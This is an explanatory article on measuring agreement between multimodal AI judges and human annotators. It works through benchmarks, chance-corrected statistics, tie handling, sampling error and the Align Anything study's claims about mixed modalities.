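# How well AI judges agree with human annotators on multimodal preferences

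## What is compared when an AI judge is checked against people?

An AI judge is a model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single response. Developers first used AI judges on text, and now also use them to evaluate systems that process or produce images, video or sound, because human evaluation of such material is slow and expensive, as Pu, Wang and colleagues note in *Judge Anything* (2025). Before a model replaces human evaluators, someone has to check that it would reach the same verdicts. The usual check is to give people and the model the same items and count how often their answers match.

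A case that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) print in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* has all the parts. A photograph shows a magazine with Italian text on it, and the question is what year stands at the top. LLaVA, an open model, answered that the year is 2014 and stopped there. Google's Gemini also answered 2014, but copied out the line of dates in which the year appears and translated it. The researchers then had two models, Gemini itself and OpenAI's GPT-4V, rank these answers along with two others. Gemini put the longer answer above the short one. GPT-4V put it below, on the ground that the magazine gives a closing date of 10 June and the answer had copied it as 1 June. Whether the objection is right depends on the lettering in the photograph. (GPT-4V had also written one of the other two answers, and that answer reads the date as 10 June too.)

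Suppose a human annotator looks at the same photograph and the same two answers, and picks the short one. Her choice between two responses to the same prompt is a pairwise preference. If researchers score models against it, it becomes the reference label. The AI judge's verdict is an AI label when it is used in place of a human label. On this pair, GPT-4V agrees with the reference label and Gemini does not. A judge's agreement rate is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the reference label, measured over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

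The agreement tally depends on whether raters can call a tie. In the pair comparison that Chen and colleagues ran, the model receives the image, the question and both answers, with instructions to weigh qualities such as relevance and accuracy and to ignore length and order. It returns A, B or a tie, with a short reason. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) allows only A or B, and it shuffles the order of the responses so that favoring the first one gives no advantage. An annotator who thinks both magazine answers are fine because both give the right year can call a tie under the first scheme, but under the second she has to choose based on a smaller difference.

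What is compared also depends on which pairs are kept in the test. For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 3,785 pairs that several small models had consistently misjudged. Human reviewers then removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both responses were incorrect, and pairs in which both were correct and differed only in style, leaving 932. If Gemini had copied the date correctly, they would probably have removed the magazine pair too.

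Measured agreement can also depend on who supplies the human labels. Chen and colleagues used six of their paper's own authors, and Pu and colleagues used ten expert annotators. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five mainland Chinese annotators to rate 626 images from 1 to 5 on questions of taste and appropriateness, such as one might ask about convenience-store food. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the groups was slightly negative, at −0.12. Six AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, differed from the American ratings by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese ratings by 1.03, so the same verdicts look better or worse depending on whose labels serve as the reference. The researchers picked many of the items because they expected the groups to disagree on them, so the result shows that this can happen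 but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Modalities and task codes

A modality is a medium of input or output: text, image, audio or video. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) labels each task by its input and output modalities, using T for text, I for image, V for video and A for audio, with a 2 for "to" between input and output. The magazine question is TI2T because its input is text and an image and its output is text. The paper's dataset of human preferences covers eight such tasks.

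| Code | Prompt | Response | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | text | text | understanding | a written question with a written answer |
| TI2T | text and image | text | understanding | a question about a photograph |
| TV2T | text and video | text | understanding | a question about a clip |
| TA2T | text and audio | text | understanding | a question about a recording |
| T2I | text | image | generation | a picture made from a description |
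| T2V | text | video | generation | a clip made from a description |
| T2A | text | audio | generation | a sound made from a description |
| TI2TI | text and image | text and image | generation | an illustrated reply to a question about a picture |

In an understanding task, the response is text about some input, while in a generation task it includes an image, audio or video. Pu and colleagues divide a longer list of fifteen combinations the same way, with five for understanding and ten for generation. The list includes rarer tasks such as making a soundtrack for a silent clip. Their labels include only the media that distinguish a task, so their image-to-text would usually be TI2T in the codes above.

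A mixed input is a prompt that combines two or more modalities. The modalities can be loosely connected, as when a written question refers to a picture, or the answer can depend on combining them. For example, one test item in *Align Anything* pairs a picture of a frightened person with the sound of a barking dog. A model needs the picture to recognize the fear and the sound to explain it. A mixed output is a response in several media, so a rater has to judge both the quality of each part and whether the parts fit together.

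These codes describe the task of the model that answers. The judge always has more to take in, because it needs the prompt and both responses. For a TI2T pair, it gets one picture and three pieces of text. For a T2I pair, the model receives only text, but the judge must compare that text with two pictures. So the claim that agreement falls as modalities mix could refer to mixing in the prompt, in the response, or only in the judge's input.

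### Criteria that travel and criteria that do not

People rarely prefer a response for just one reason. Ji and colleagues divide the criteria people use into modality-agnostic ones, which apply to every kind of response, and modality-specific ones, which apply only to some media. Prompt adherence is modality-agnostic, since a rater can judge whether an essay, a song or a video did what the prompt asked. Natural motion, which a rater can judge in a video of a running horse but not in a paragraph about one, is modality-specific.

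The magazine pair has no motion in it, but it has a criterion that makes sense only where there is a picture, namely whether the words an answer quotes match the words in the photograph. On prompt adherence the two AI judges agree. Both accept, in their written reasons, that each answer gives the year the question asked for. They part over the quotation. GPT-4V marked the date as a misreading, while Gemini repeated "1 GIUGNO" without objection and gave the answer credit for its extra detail. (Gemini's reasons also credit the answer with naming the city and the organiser of the event, which the printed answer does not do.)

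An overall verdict reduces all of this to one letter. The imagined annotator may have chosen the short answer because she noticed the wrong date, or because she likes short answers. GPT-4V's agreement with her counts the same in either case. Asking raters for a separate verdict on each criterion is one way to distinguish these reasons. It also lets a researcher see whether a judge fails on criteria shared by every task or on those specific to a particular medium.

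### What the labels are for

Developers use AI labels to rank models, to train reward models and to build preference datasets. An error does different damage in each.

Rankings of models tolerate the most judge error, provided the errors are random. Pu and colleagues built an automated arena in which two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the winner. The arena turns the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the winner gains points and the loser drops them, with larger changes for upsets. Random errors tend to cancel over many matches, leaving the order of the models intact, but a consistent bias does not. Pu and colleagues chose Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge because it had matched people best in their tests, and it also came top of the arena's understanding table. It may have been the best model, and they attributed its place to its handling of long inputs and its reasoning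 across media. But the ranking alone cannot show whether its answers were better or the judge favored its own style.

A reward model scores a second model's responses, and developers train the second model to raise its average score. The reward model is itself fitted to pairwise preferences. A consistent error in those preferences does more harm here than in a ranking, because training pushes the second model towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. A bias towards longer answers is a plausible example. When Chen and colleagues had answers lengthened without changing their meaning, the scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and those Gemini gave rose by 0.75. A reward model fitted to such scores would train the second model to make its answers longer without adding content.

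A preference dataset stores the pairs themselves: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some datasets rest largely on AI labels. The labels in VLFeedback, a collection of responses to questions about images, came from GPT-4V, and Ji and colleagues had multimodal models work alongside human annotators. Developers can fit a reward model to these pairs or skip that step with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on each pair so as to raise the quantity

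```
log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x)] )
```

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π0 is the same probability before training, β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the label is wrong, y_w and y_l change places, the expression inside the brackets changes sign, and the same training step pushes the model towards the worse response. Randomly scattered labelling errors mostly weaken the training signal, but errors in the same direction teach the wrong preference to every model later trained on the dataset.

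There is some direct evidence that better judges lead to better results. Li and colleagues had two small models each produce eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, and had six judges each pick the best of the eight. With GPT-4o as the judge, one small model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, accuracy on *VL-RewardBench* correlated with the gain at 0.946 for one small model and 0.914 for the other. Six judges is a small sample, and some *VL-RewardBench* questions come from MMMU-Pro, which probably raises the correlation. The experiment also tested only selection, not training. Still, the results suggest that judge errors don't cancel out. Lee and colleagues argue that the effect can also persist over the longer term, because judge outputs serve as both training signal and ground truth for leaderboards, so a bias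 in today's judge can enter the metric developers use to train the next model.

### The 2024 benchmark

Systematic checks of this kind for images began with Chen and colleagues, whose figures are out of date because the models they tested have long been superseded. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, including photographs, charts, mathematics problems and web pages. Six models generated about 17,000 responses. Eleven models then judged responses in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses with ties allowed, and a ranking of several responses from best to worst.

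GPT-4V came closest to the human labels, matching them on 63.6% of pairs, or 77.3% with ties excluded. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect. Its rankings were an average distance of 0.361 from the human ones, where 0 means the same order. Chen and colleagues concluded that models judge pairs well but score and rank poorly. These three results cannot establish that, because they are measured on different scales. Better support comes from a separate exercise in which annotators read GPT-4V's verdicts and said yes or no to each. They accepted 79.3% of its choices between pairs, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings.

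That exercise also shows that measured agreement depends heavily on how it is checked. Across its ten datasets, GPT-4V's verdicts matched independent human labels on 68.3% of pairs, ties included. When people were shown the verdicts, they accepted 79.3% of them. Some of the gap may come from pairs where either choice is defensible, and some from people being persuaded by GPT-4V's written argument.

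In another of the paper's tests, on a smaller sample, GPT-4V judged from the text alone, without the image. It picked the same response as people on 86.8% of the pairs without ties, and adding a detailed written description of the image raised that only to 87.8%. With ties allowed, agreement was 49.1% without the description and 54.4% with it. The samples differ, so these figures are not comparable with the 77.3% above. But they suggest that a judge can often agree with people about answers to a question on a picture without having seen the picture.

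## How is agreement measured, and what does a given percentage mean?

Any agreement figure depends on several choices. One is whether raters can call a tie, which made a big difference to GPT-4V's results. Most studies make these choices in roughly the same order.

### From a sample of pairs to a percentage

Researchers start by sampling pairs of outputs. For *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 14 systems make videos from written shot lists, then drew 540 pairs of videos made by different systems from the same script. They rotated the pairings so that every two systems were compared about equally often, and put each system's video on the left of the screen in about half of its pairs.

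In *MSBench*, annotators watched both videos in each pair to the end and either picked the better one or called them about the same. Three annotators judged the same 30 pairs, and a single annotator judged each of the other 510. Having only one annotator for most pairs covers more videos, but leaves little data on how often annotators agree with one another.

Next, the judge labels the same pairs. AI judges can favor a response because of its position, as *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark of audio-video generation, mentions. One remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the responses swapped the second time, but researchers differ on what to do when the two answers conflict. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) counts the conflict as a tie. Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026), in *AVENUE*, a benchmark for models that edit video clips, use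 the swap when a judge has given two edits the same score, and drop the pair if the answers conflict. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) asks only once, with the responses in random order.

These rules can give different figures for the same judge. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs and matches the human label on 60 of the other 80. Dropping the 20 gives 75% agreement. Counting them as ties gives 60% if the human never chose a tie. Showing each pair once in random order gives about 70%, because a judge that always favors the response in one position will match the human label on about half of the 20.

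Ties in the human labels raise a similar problem. *Omni-Reward* (2025) scores judges in two settings, one with tied pairs removed and one with "tie" as a third possible answer. The second is usually much harder. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that DeQA-Score, an image-quality model, matched human judgments of which video looked better 69.6% of the time without ties and 41.1% with them. The model gives decimal scores, which are rarely equal, so it probably got nearly every tied pair wrong. That would roughly account for the drop if people had judged 40% of the pairs to be ties.

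The scoring of a judge's ties also affects the percentage. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes pairs by damaging one property of a generated video, so the better version is known in advance, and it counts a tie as wrong. A reward model called LiFT scored 19.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. However, it tied on 61% of pairs and was right on about half of the rest, so it did no worse than guessing when it chose a video. Another model, VisionReward, scored 58.0% with ties on 21% of pairs. Excluding its ties raises its score above 70% and moves it from seventh to second among the nine reward models.

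When several annotators label each item, researchers also have to choose whether to score the judge against each annotator and average the results, or to score it against the majority label. Agreement with the majority is usually higher because one annotator's mistake rarely changes the majority label.

The last step is to count matches, overall and for each criterion. *Omni-Reward* includes the criterion in each item, so the same pair of responses can have different winners under different criteria. Splitting the results by criterion also makes the samples smaller. In *MSBench*, annotators rated 218 videos for aesthetic quality, but only 108 for whether faces stayed the same between shots, because many scripts have no recurring face.

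### One hundred pairs, worked through

Suppose a human and an AI judge each choose between A and B on 100 pairs, with no ties.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human picks A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Human picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 pairs, so the agreement rate is 70%. But two raters who ignored the responses and picked letters at random, in the same proportions, would also agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

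```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
p_o = 0.70
p_e = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50
κ = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Scott's pi uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. A makes up 110 of the 200 labels, or 55%, so p_e is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and pi is 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. Pi assumes that both raters have the same underlying tendency to pick A, so it comes out slightly below kappa when their rates of picking A differ.

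On A-or-B pairs, neither statistic adds much to the agreement rate if the researchers have shuffled which response is A. About half the human labels will be A whatever the quality of the responses, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 75% would give a kappa of about 0.50.

The 70% is also only an estimate, since another 100 pairs from the same source would give a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margins are:

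```
one task:              1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100)      ≈ 0.09
gap between two tasks: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100)  ≈ 0.13
```

If a judge agrees with human annotators on 70 of 100 pairs, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. When two tasks have 100 pairs each, their measured rates must differ by roughly 13 points before the gap can be distinguished from sampling error. Scores of 70% on questions about pictures and 60% on questions about videos are therefore not enough to show that video is harder. Even if the true gap were 13 points, the measured gap would be that large only about half the time. Distinguishing a measured gap of 5 points from sampling error would take about 650 pairs per task.

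These margins assume the pairs are independent. When many pairs share a prompt, the judge tends to get them right or wrong together, so the real margin is wider. Two judges are easier to compare when they score the same pairs, because the hard items are the same for both and some of the error cancels.

### Statistics for other kinds of label

Chance correction matters more when one label dominates, as often happens when raters mark responses correct or incorrect. In an extreme case from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), annotators agreed on 92.6% of items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.067. They had marked almost everything correct, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. With chance agreement set at 50%, an adjusted kappa was 0.853. The annotators rarely disagreed, but the data contained too few errors to tell whether they would have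 agreed on which items were wrong.

Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when the labels are evenly split, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates. But if the study used two categories, these figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, close to the 50% that an even split gives.

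Graded labels need a statistic that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa does this for two raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses it on grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, so a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 counts less than one between 0 and 1. For more than two annotators, the paper also uses Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to any number of raters.

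Krippendorff's alpha is more general still:

```
α = 1 − D_o / D_e
```

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On the 100 pairs above, alpha is about 0.40. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses the version of alpha for ordered grades. Its three human annotators gave the same grade 51% of the time and were within one step of each other 79% of the time, and their alpha was 0.69.

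For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the panel figure is higher whenever raters agree at all. With five annotators, Huang and colleagues report panel ICCs of 0.68 for aesthetic quality and 0.97 for whether the cuts between shots were of the requested type. The 0.68 is equivalent to about 0.30 for a single annotator, so a judge trained or tested on one person's aesthetic ratings would have far noisier labels than one using the panel's average.

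| Labels | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| A or B in shuffled order | agreement rate |
| A, B or tie; correct or incorrect | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi, beside the agreement rate |
| Categories from more than two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered grades | weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any of these with labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical ratings | intraclass correlation |
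| Orderings of responses or systems | Kendall's tau or Spearman's correlation |

Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for most of these measures. A judge that scores every response one point below the human rating correlates perfectly with the human ratings but never gives the same score.

### People as the yardstick

Whether 70% agreement is a good result depends on how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. If annotators match each other 95% of the time, the judge fails to detect things that people notice. If they match 72% of the time, the judge agrees with them about as often as another annotator would.

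*AVENUE* reports both figures. The models it tests edit the picture or sound of a clip from written instructions, for example turning the picture into a cartoon while leaving the sound alone. Kim and colleagues sampled 60 edits, and thirteen people ranked the competing systems' outputs, which gave 260 pairs. Five AI judges scored the same outputs, and the higher-scoring output in each pair counted as the judge's preference. The main judge was Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes in video and sound.

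| Measure | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one person at a time | 67.0% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| Agreement with the majority of twelve people | 72.5% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Kendall's tau with the combined human ranking | 0.353 | 0.440 | 0.546 |

For the majority row, Kim and colleagues left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge with the majority of the other twelve. Agreement is higher on this measure for both people and Qwen3-Omni, but people gain more, so the gap grows from 4.1 to 6.7 points. Comparing against individual labels lowers both figures and hides part of the gap, because those labels reflect mistakes and personal tastes that neither a judge nor another person can predict.

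Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Kim and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties. Tau falls quickly on short rankings. With three outputs, one pair in opposite orders lowers tau from 1 to 0.33, and most edits in the study seem to have had only three or four outputs.

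How close Qwen3-Omni comes to people therefore depends on the measure. Its agreement with individual annotators is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the human rate, while its tau is about two-thirds of the human tau. The best judge also depends on the measure, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the other two. With 260 pairs from only 60 edits, the margin of error on each agreement rate is at least 6 points, so the order of these two judges is uncertain.

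Each judge left some pairs undecided, so for each one Kim and colleagues recalculated human agreement on only the pairs that judge had decided. This was sensible because pairs that a judge cannot decide are probably hard for people too, and removing them only from the judge's figure would make the judge look better than it is. The table gives the average human agreement over the five judges.

A verbal label for a judge's kappa is no substitute for comparing it with the kappa between humans on the same task. On a common scale, used in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), on machine-written literature surveys, the judge's average kappa with human experts was 0.646, and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.696. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where raters compared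 answers with a known correct answer, people reached 0.801. A judge's kappa of 0.646 would count as "substantial" in both studies, but it would be close to the human kappa only in the first.

The human figure also has to be calculated the same way as the judge's. In *M-GATE*, the average rating from three AI judges correlates at 0.78 with the average from three people, while individual people's ratings correlate with each other at about 0.71. The paper calls the judges' agreement with people at least as high as agreement among people, but averages are less noisy than individual ratings. By the standard formula for averaged ratings (Spearman–Brown), the averages from two panels of three such people should correlate at about 0.88, well above the judges' 0.78.

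### The Modality Maturity Index

Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, report both raw and corrected agreement, for single responses instead of pairs. They gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, and tested them on 893 prompts, some of which call for several media at once. Human annotators marked the text, image, audio or video in each response as correct or incorrect. The AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, applied a human-written rubric for the prompt, one criterion at a time. Patel and colleagues recorded its verdict as "correct" only if it found that the output fully met every criterion. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

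| Output | Judgements | Agreement | Scott's pi | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Image | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video has the highest raw agreement but only the third-highest pi. Its chance agreement of 63% means that about three-quarters of the video verdicts were the same label, so raters would often have matched by chance. The sampling error on video's pi is also large, about 0.14 either way, so its place below audio is uncertain. The 7.9-point gap in raw agreement between video and image is just above the roughly 7 points that sampling error allows, but it is weaker evidence of a real difference because it is the widest of six possible gaps.

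The overall pi is higher than the pi for three of the four outputs, probably because "correct" is the more common label for some outputs and "incorrect" for others. Pooling them lowers chance agreement to about 50%, and a judge then gets credit for knowing which kinds of output tend to be bad. An overall figure can therefore hide weaker agreement within each modality.

Patel and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and found some plain judge errors, such as taking a 30-second recording to be 20 seconds long. But most of the cases where the judge accepted what people had rejected were edits that had not stayed faithful to the original picture or clip. The rubrics probably contributed, because the rubric writers were told to include only criteria that a grader could settle without looking at the input. They therefore could not ask directly whether the rest of a picture had stayed the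 same. Some of the disagreement thus comes from people and the judge answering different questions. The strict rule for combining criteria matters less, since the best alternative cut-off raised agreement only to 73.2%.

The study doesn't report how often people agree with each other on these items, so 74.4% on video could be close to what two people would reach or well below it.

### Filtering and the choice of pairs

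Many benchmarks use consensus filtering, which drops the pairs that people disagree about. Suppose three annotators label 100 pairs, agreeing unanimously on 60 and splitting two to one on the other 40. A judge matches the majority on 48 of the unanimous pairs and 22 of the split ones. The judge agrees with individual annotators 69% of the time, and the annotators agree with one another 73% of the time. If the researchers keep only the unanimous pairs, the judge's figure rises to 80% and the human figure to 100%. Filtering raises the judge's score but makes the gap between the judge and the annotators much wider, even though none of their choices have changed.

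*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, whose tasks include making and editing images, consists of pairs with strong consensus among expert annotators. People score above 90% on it, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66–75%, and the older GPT-4o scores 59%. The gap of 15 points or more between people and judges isn't comparable with the 4-point gap in *AVENUE*, because *AVENUE* kept pairs that people disagreed about. Filtering is justified because the remaining pairs have an answer that researchers can defend, but a score on them does not predict how often a judge would match people on unfiltered pairs.

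Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. Scores tend to be lower on *VL-RewardBench*, which started from pairs that several small models had misjudged, and higher when a strong generator is paired with a weak one. Li and colleagues found in *IsoVRBench* that 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench, an older collection of human preferences between videos, can be predicted from the identity of the two systems alone. A judge that scores 74% there may have learned only which system tends to be better. On the *IsoVRBench* pairs, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 85.5% of the time when a smaller model had made the worse video, but 58.9% of the time when the worse video was the same clip with its segments out of order. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller effect with pictures in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Judges were right over 80% of the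 time when the worse answer both misdescribed the picture and reasoned badly, and accuracy fell by more than 10% when only the description was wrong.

### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A judge can disagree with people on many pairs and still rank systems much as they do. The automatic score in *MSBench*, which combines specialised vision models with an AI judge, was higher for the video that annotators preferred in 67.1% of judgements without ties. One annotator's choice matched another's 77.0% of the time, though this figure comes from only 74 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 10 points. Yet the ranking of the 14 systems by automatic score had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from human preferences, where 1 means the same order.

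Averaging explains most of the difference between agreement on individual prompts and agreement on system rankings. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever system they prefer. It picks X on 420 of those 600 prompts and on 120 of the other 400, so X wins 540 times. X's lead is smaller, but it still ranks first. Now suppose the judge is biased toward Y's style. It agrees with people on 360 of the prompts where they prefer X and 340 of those where they prefer Y. Agreement is still 70%, but X wins only 420 times and the ranking is reversed. Researchers therefore have to check the ranking separately from the agreement rate.

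*MSBench* may show both patterns among its separate measures. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.31 on single videos to 0.66 on systems for physical plausibility, and from 0.39 to 0.85 for background consistency. For technical quality, which a specialised model scored, it fell from 0.40 to 0.31. The drop could mean that the model consistently favors some systems, although a correlation over 14 systems is too uncertain to confirm this.

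Huang and colleagues also replaced their AI judge, Qwen3.8, with a model from another developer. The overall ranking of systems hardly changed (correlation 0.996), partly because the judge supplies only four of the eleven measures. But on individual videos, the two judges' scores for physical plausibility correlated at 0.26. A developer could use either judge to rank systems, but a preference dataset built from the plausibility scores would depend heavily on which judge produced them.

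## What did the Align Anything study find about mixed modalities?

In December 2024, Ji and colleagues concluded that AI can partly replace human judgment of responses, but that its preferences match people's less well when a task involves several media. Their AI judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the finding is about 2024 models. The evidence is also less direct than the conclusion suggests. The paper's task-by-task percentages measure agreement between people. The comparison between people and AI appears in a chart, and the text around it gives no percentages.

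### Building the dataset

The chart and percentages come from work on a dataset of 200,000 preference annotations across the eight tasks introduced earlier, from plain text (T2T) to illustrated replies (TI2TI). Ji and colleagues took prompts from public datasets. The video questions, for example, used driving footage and first-person recordings, and the audio questions used music and speech. Multimodal models then rewrote the prompts to put more weight on following instructions, and various open and commercial models answered them.

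Human annotators and an AI annotator scored the responses from 0 to 3 on each criterion and gave their reasons. The AI annotator was GPT-4o for text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro for video and audio, because the researchers considered these the best models available for each. Humans and AI also both contributed written feedback on each response, with a critique and a suggested refinement. The dataset therefore has no clear separation between human and AI labels.

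Three criteria are modality-agnostic and apply to all eight tasks:

- Prompt adherence is whether the response contains what the prompt asked for and stays relevant to any picture, clip or recording in it.
- Rule conformity is whether the response respects the logical, physical, biological or scientific principles that apply to the scene or topic.
- Information richness is how deep, detailed and complete the response is.

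The other seven are modality-specific.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | coherent, grammatical, easily understood text | T2T, TI2T, TV2T, TA2T, TI2TI |
| Aesthetics | light, color, detail and emotional effect; for audio, clean sound without noise or distortion | T2I, T2V, T2A, TI2TI |
| Cross-modal consistency | text and image that match in content, style and message | TI2TI |
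| Audio consistency | steady tone and rhythm, no abrupt changes | T2A |
| Temporal consistency | smooth transitions between frames | T2V |
| Content coherence | parts of the video that make sense together | T2V |
| Motion naturalness | fluid, physically believable movement | T2V |

The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Rule conformity and motion naturalness both cover physical plausibility, so a video of a horse whose legs pass through each other could lose points on both. In an essay, rule conformity is mostly about logic, so a rater who scores it on an essay and then on a video is judging rather different things.

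The criteria also don't directly cover whether an answer describes a picture or recording correctly. In the magazine example, Gemini's answer may have miscopied a date, which an annotator could penalize only under prompt adherence. An annotator who reads that criterion narrowly would ignore the possible error and still give the answer credit for information richness. Two careful annotators could therefore judge the answer differently, and an AI judge could disagree with both.

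To give an overall preference, raters also have to weigh the criteria against each other. Suppose a prompt asks for a video of a woman standing up. In one clip she rises with a jerk, and in the other she sits still in beautiful light. Two annotators could agree on each clip's scores for all seven criteria and still choose different winners, because one cares more about the prompt and the other about the look. Ji and colleagues similarly say that the trade-offs behind a preference become more complex as modalities are added.

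### The agreement figures

The agreement table compares annotation with and without the written feedback. Its caption describes the figures as human preference agreement. The averages and gaps below are calculated from its entries.

| | T2T | Other seven tasks | Average of the seven | Average gap to T2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written feedback | 73.2% | 58.7–63.2% | about 61.7% | about 11.5 points |
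| With written feedback | 74.1% | 64.3–70.5% | about 67.7% | about 6.4 points |

Without feedback, agreement on text is at least 10 points higher than on any of the other seven tasks. If there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreement on those seven tasks exceeded it by only about half as much as agreement on text did. The seven figures are close together, and if each is based on about 100 pairs, sampling error alone could explain the differences among them.

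That closeness is evidence against the idea that mixed prompts cause the drop in agreement. Three of the seven tasks, T2I, T2V and T2A, have text-only prompts. If combining media in the prompt caused the drop, agreement on these three should have stayed near 73%, but it fell into the same range as on questions about images, video and audio. Agreement on TI2TI, which has two media in the prompt and two in the response, the most mixing of any task in the study, is also in that range.

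The claim could still hold if "mixed" refers to everything the rater is given, which combines media in all seven tasks, even where the prompt is only text. But the study has no task in which raters work with only pictures or only sound, such as choosing the better of two edits to a photograph without written instructions. The table therefore can't separate the effect of mixing media from the effect of judging anything other than text.

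The seven gaps are also all measured against the same T2T baseline. If the T2T pairs happened to be easy, all seven gaps would widen, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence for a fall in agreement.

Written feedback raised agreement by an average of about 6 points on the seven tasks with other media, compared with 0.9 for text. This removed over two-fifths of the gap between those tasks and text. Agreement must have risen on all seven, because the highest figure without feedback, 63.2%, is lower than the lowest figure with it, 64.3%.

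Agreement may have improved because having to write a critique made annotators look or listen again and notice things they had been overlooking, such as a click in a recording or an extra finger in a picture. If so, much of the disagreement came from inattention or vague standards, which better procedures can fix, and less of it from taste. Shared feedback may also have pulled annotators toward the same answer. Since AI models helped write the feedback, anyone who read it before choosing may have been persuaded by it, as may have happened to the people who reviewed GPT-4V's verdicts for Chen and colleagues. In that case, agreement would go up without the labels getting any better. Testing whether agreement still improves when annotators write their labels before seeing anyone else's feedback would help to decide between the two explanations.

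The annotators were a single team of 45 experienced people. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the team was not diverse enough to represent human preferences in general. A team that has worked together under the same guidelines will probably agree with each other more than the public would. The difference may be largest on aesthetics, since taste varies between groups, as it did between the American and Chinese annotators in *Jury Duty*.

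### The comparison with AI

Ji and colleagues compared AI with people by drawing 100 random pairs from each task and having ten annotators choose between the responses. They measured and charted agreement on the modality-agnostic criteria and on overall preference, which also includes the modality-specific criteria. They also looked at the modality-specific criteria separately and report that AI performs effectively "in certain modality-specific tasks", without naming the tasks. They write that both "consistency and accuracy" between AI and human preferences decline in multimodal scenarios.

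Without percentages, readers can't tell how large the decline is, whether it exceeds the sampling error on 100 pairs, or how much of the agreement is due to chance. The supplement has tables for the training settings and benchmark scores but not for this comparison.

In their description, Ji and colleagues also don't say whether all ten annotators judged every pair or divided the pairs among themselves, or whether the AI was scored against the majority or against one person at a time, a choice that made a clear difference in *AVENUE*. They don't say whether annotators had already seen the AI's scores, which would raise agreement. They also don't explain how accuracy differs from consistency when both are measured only against people's choices.

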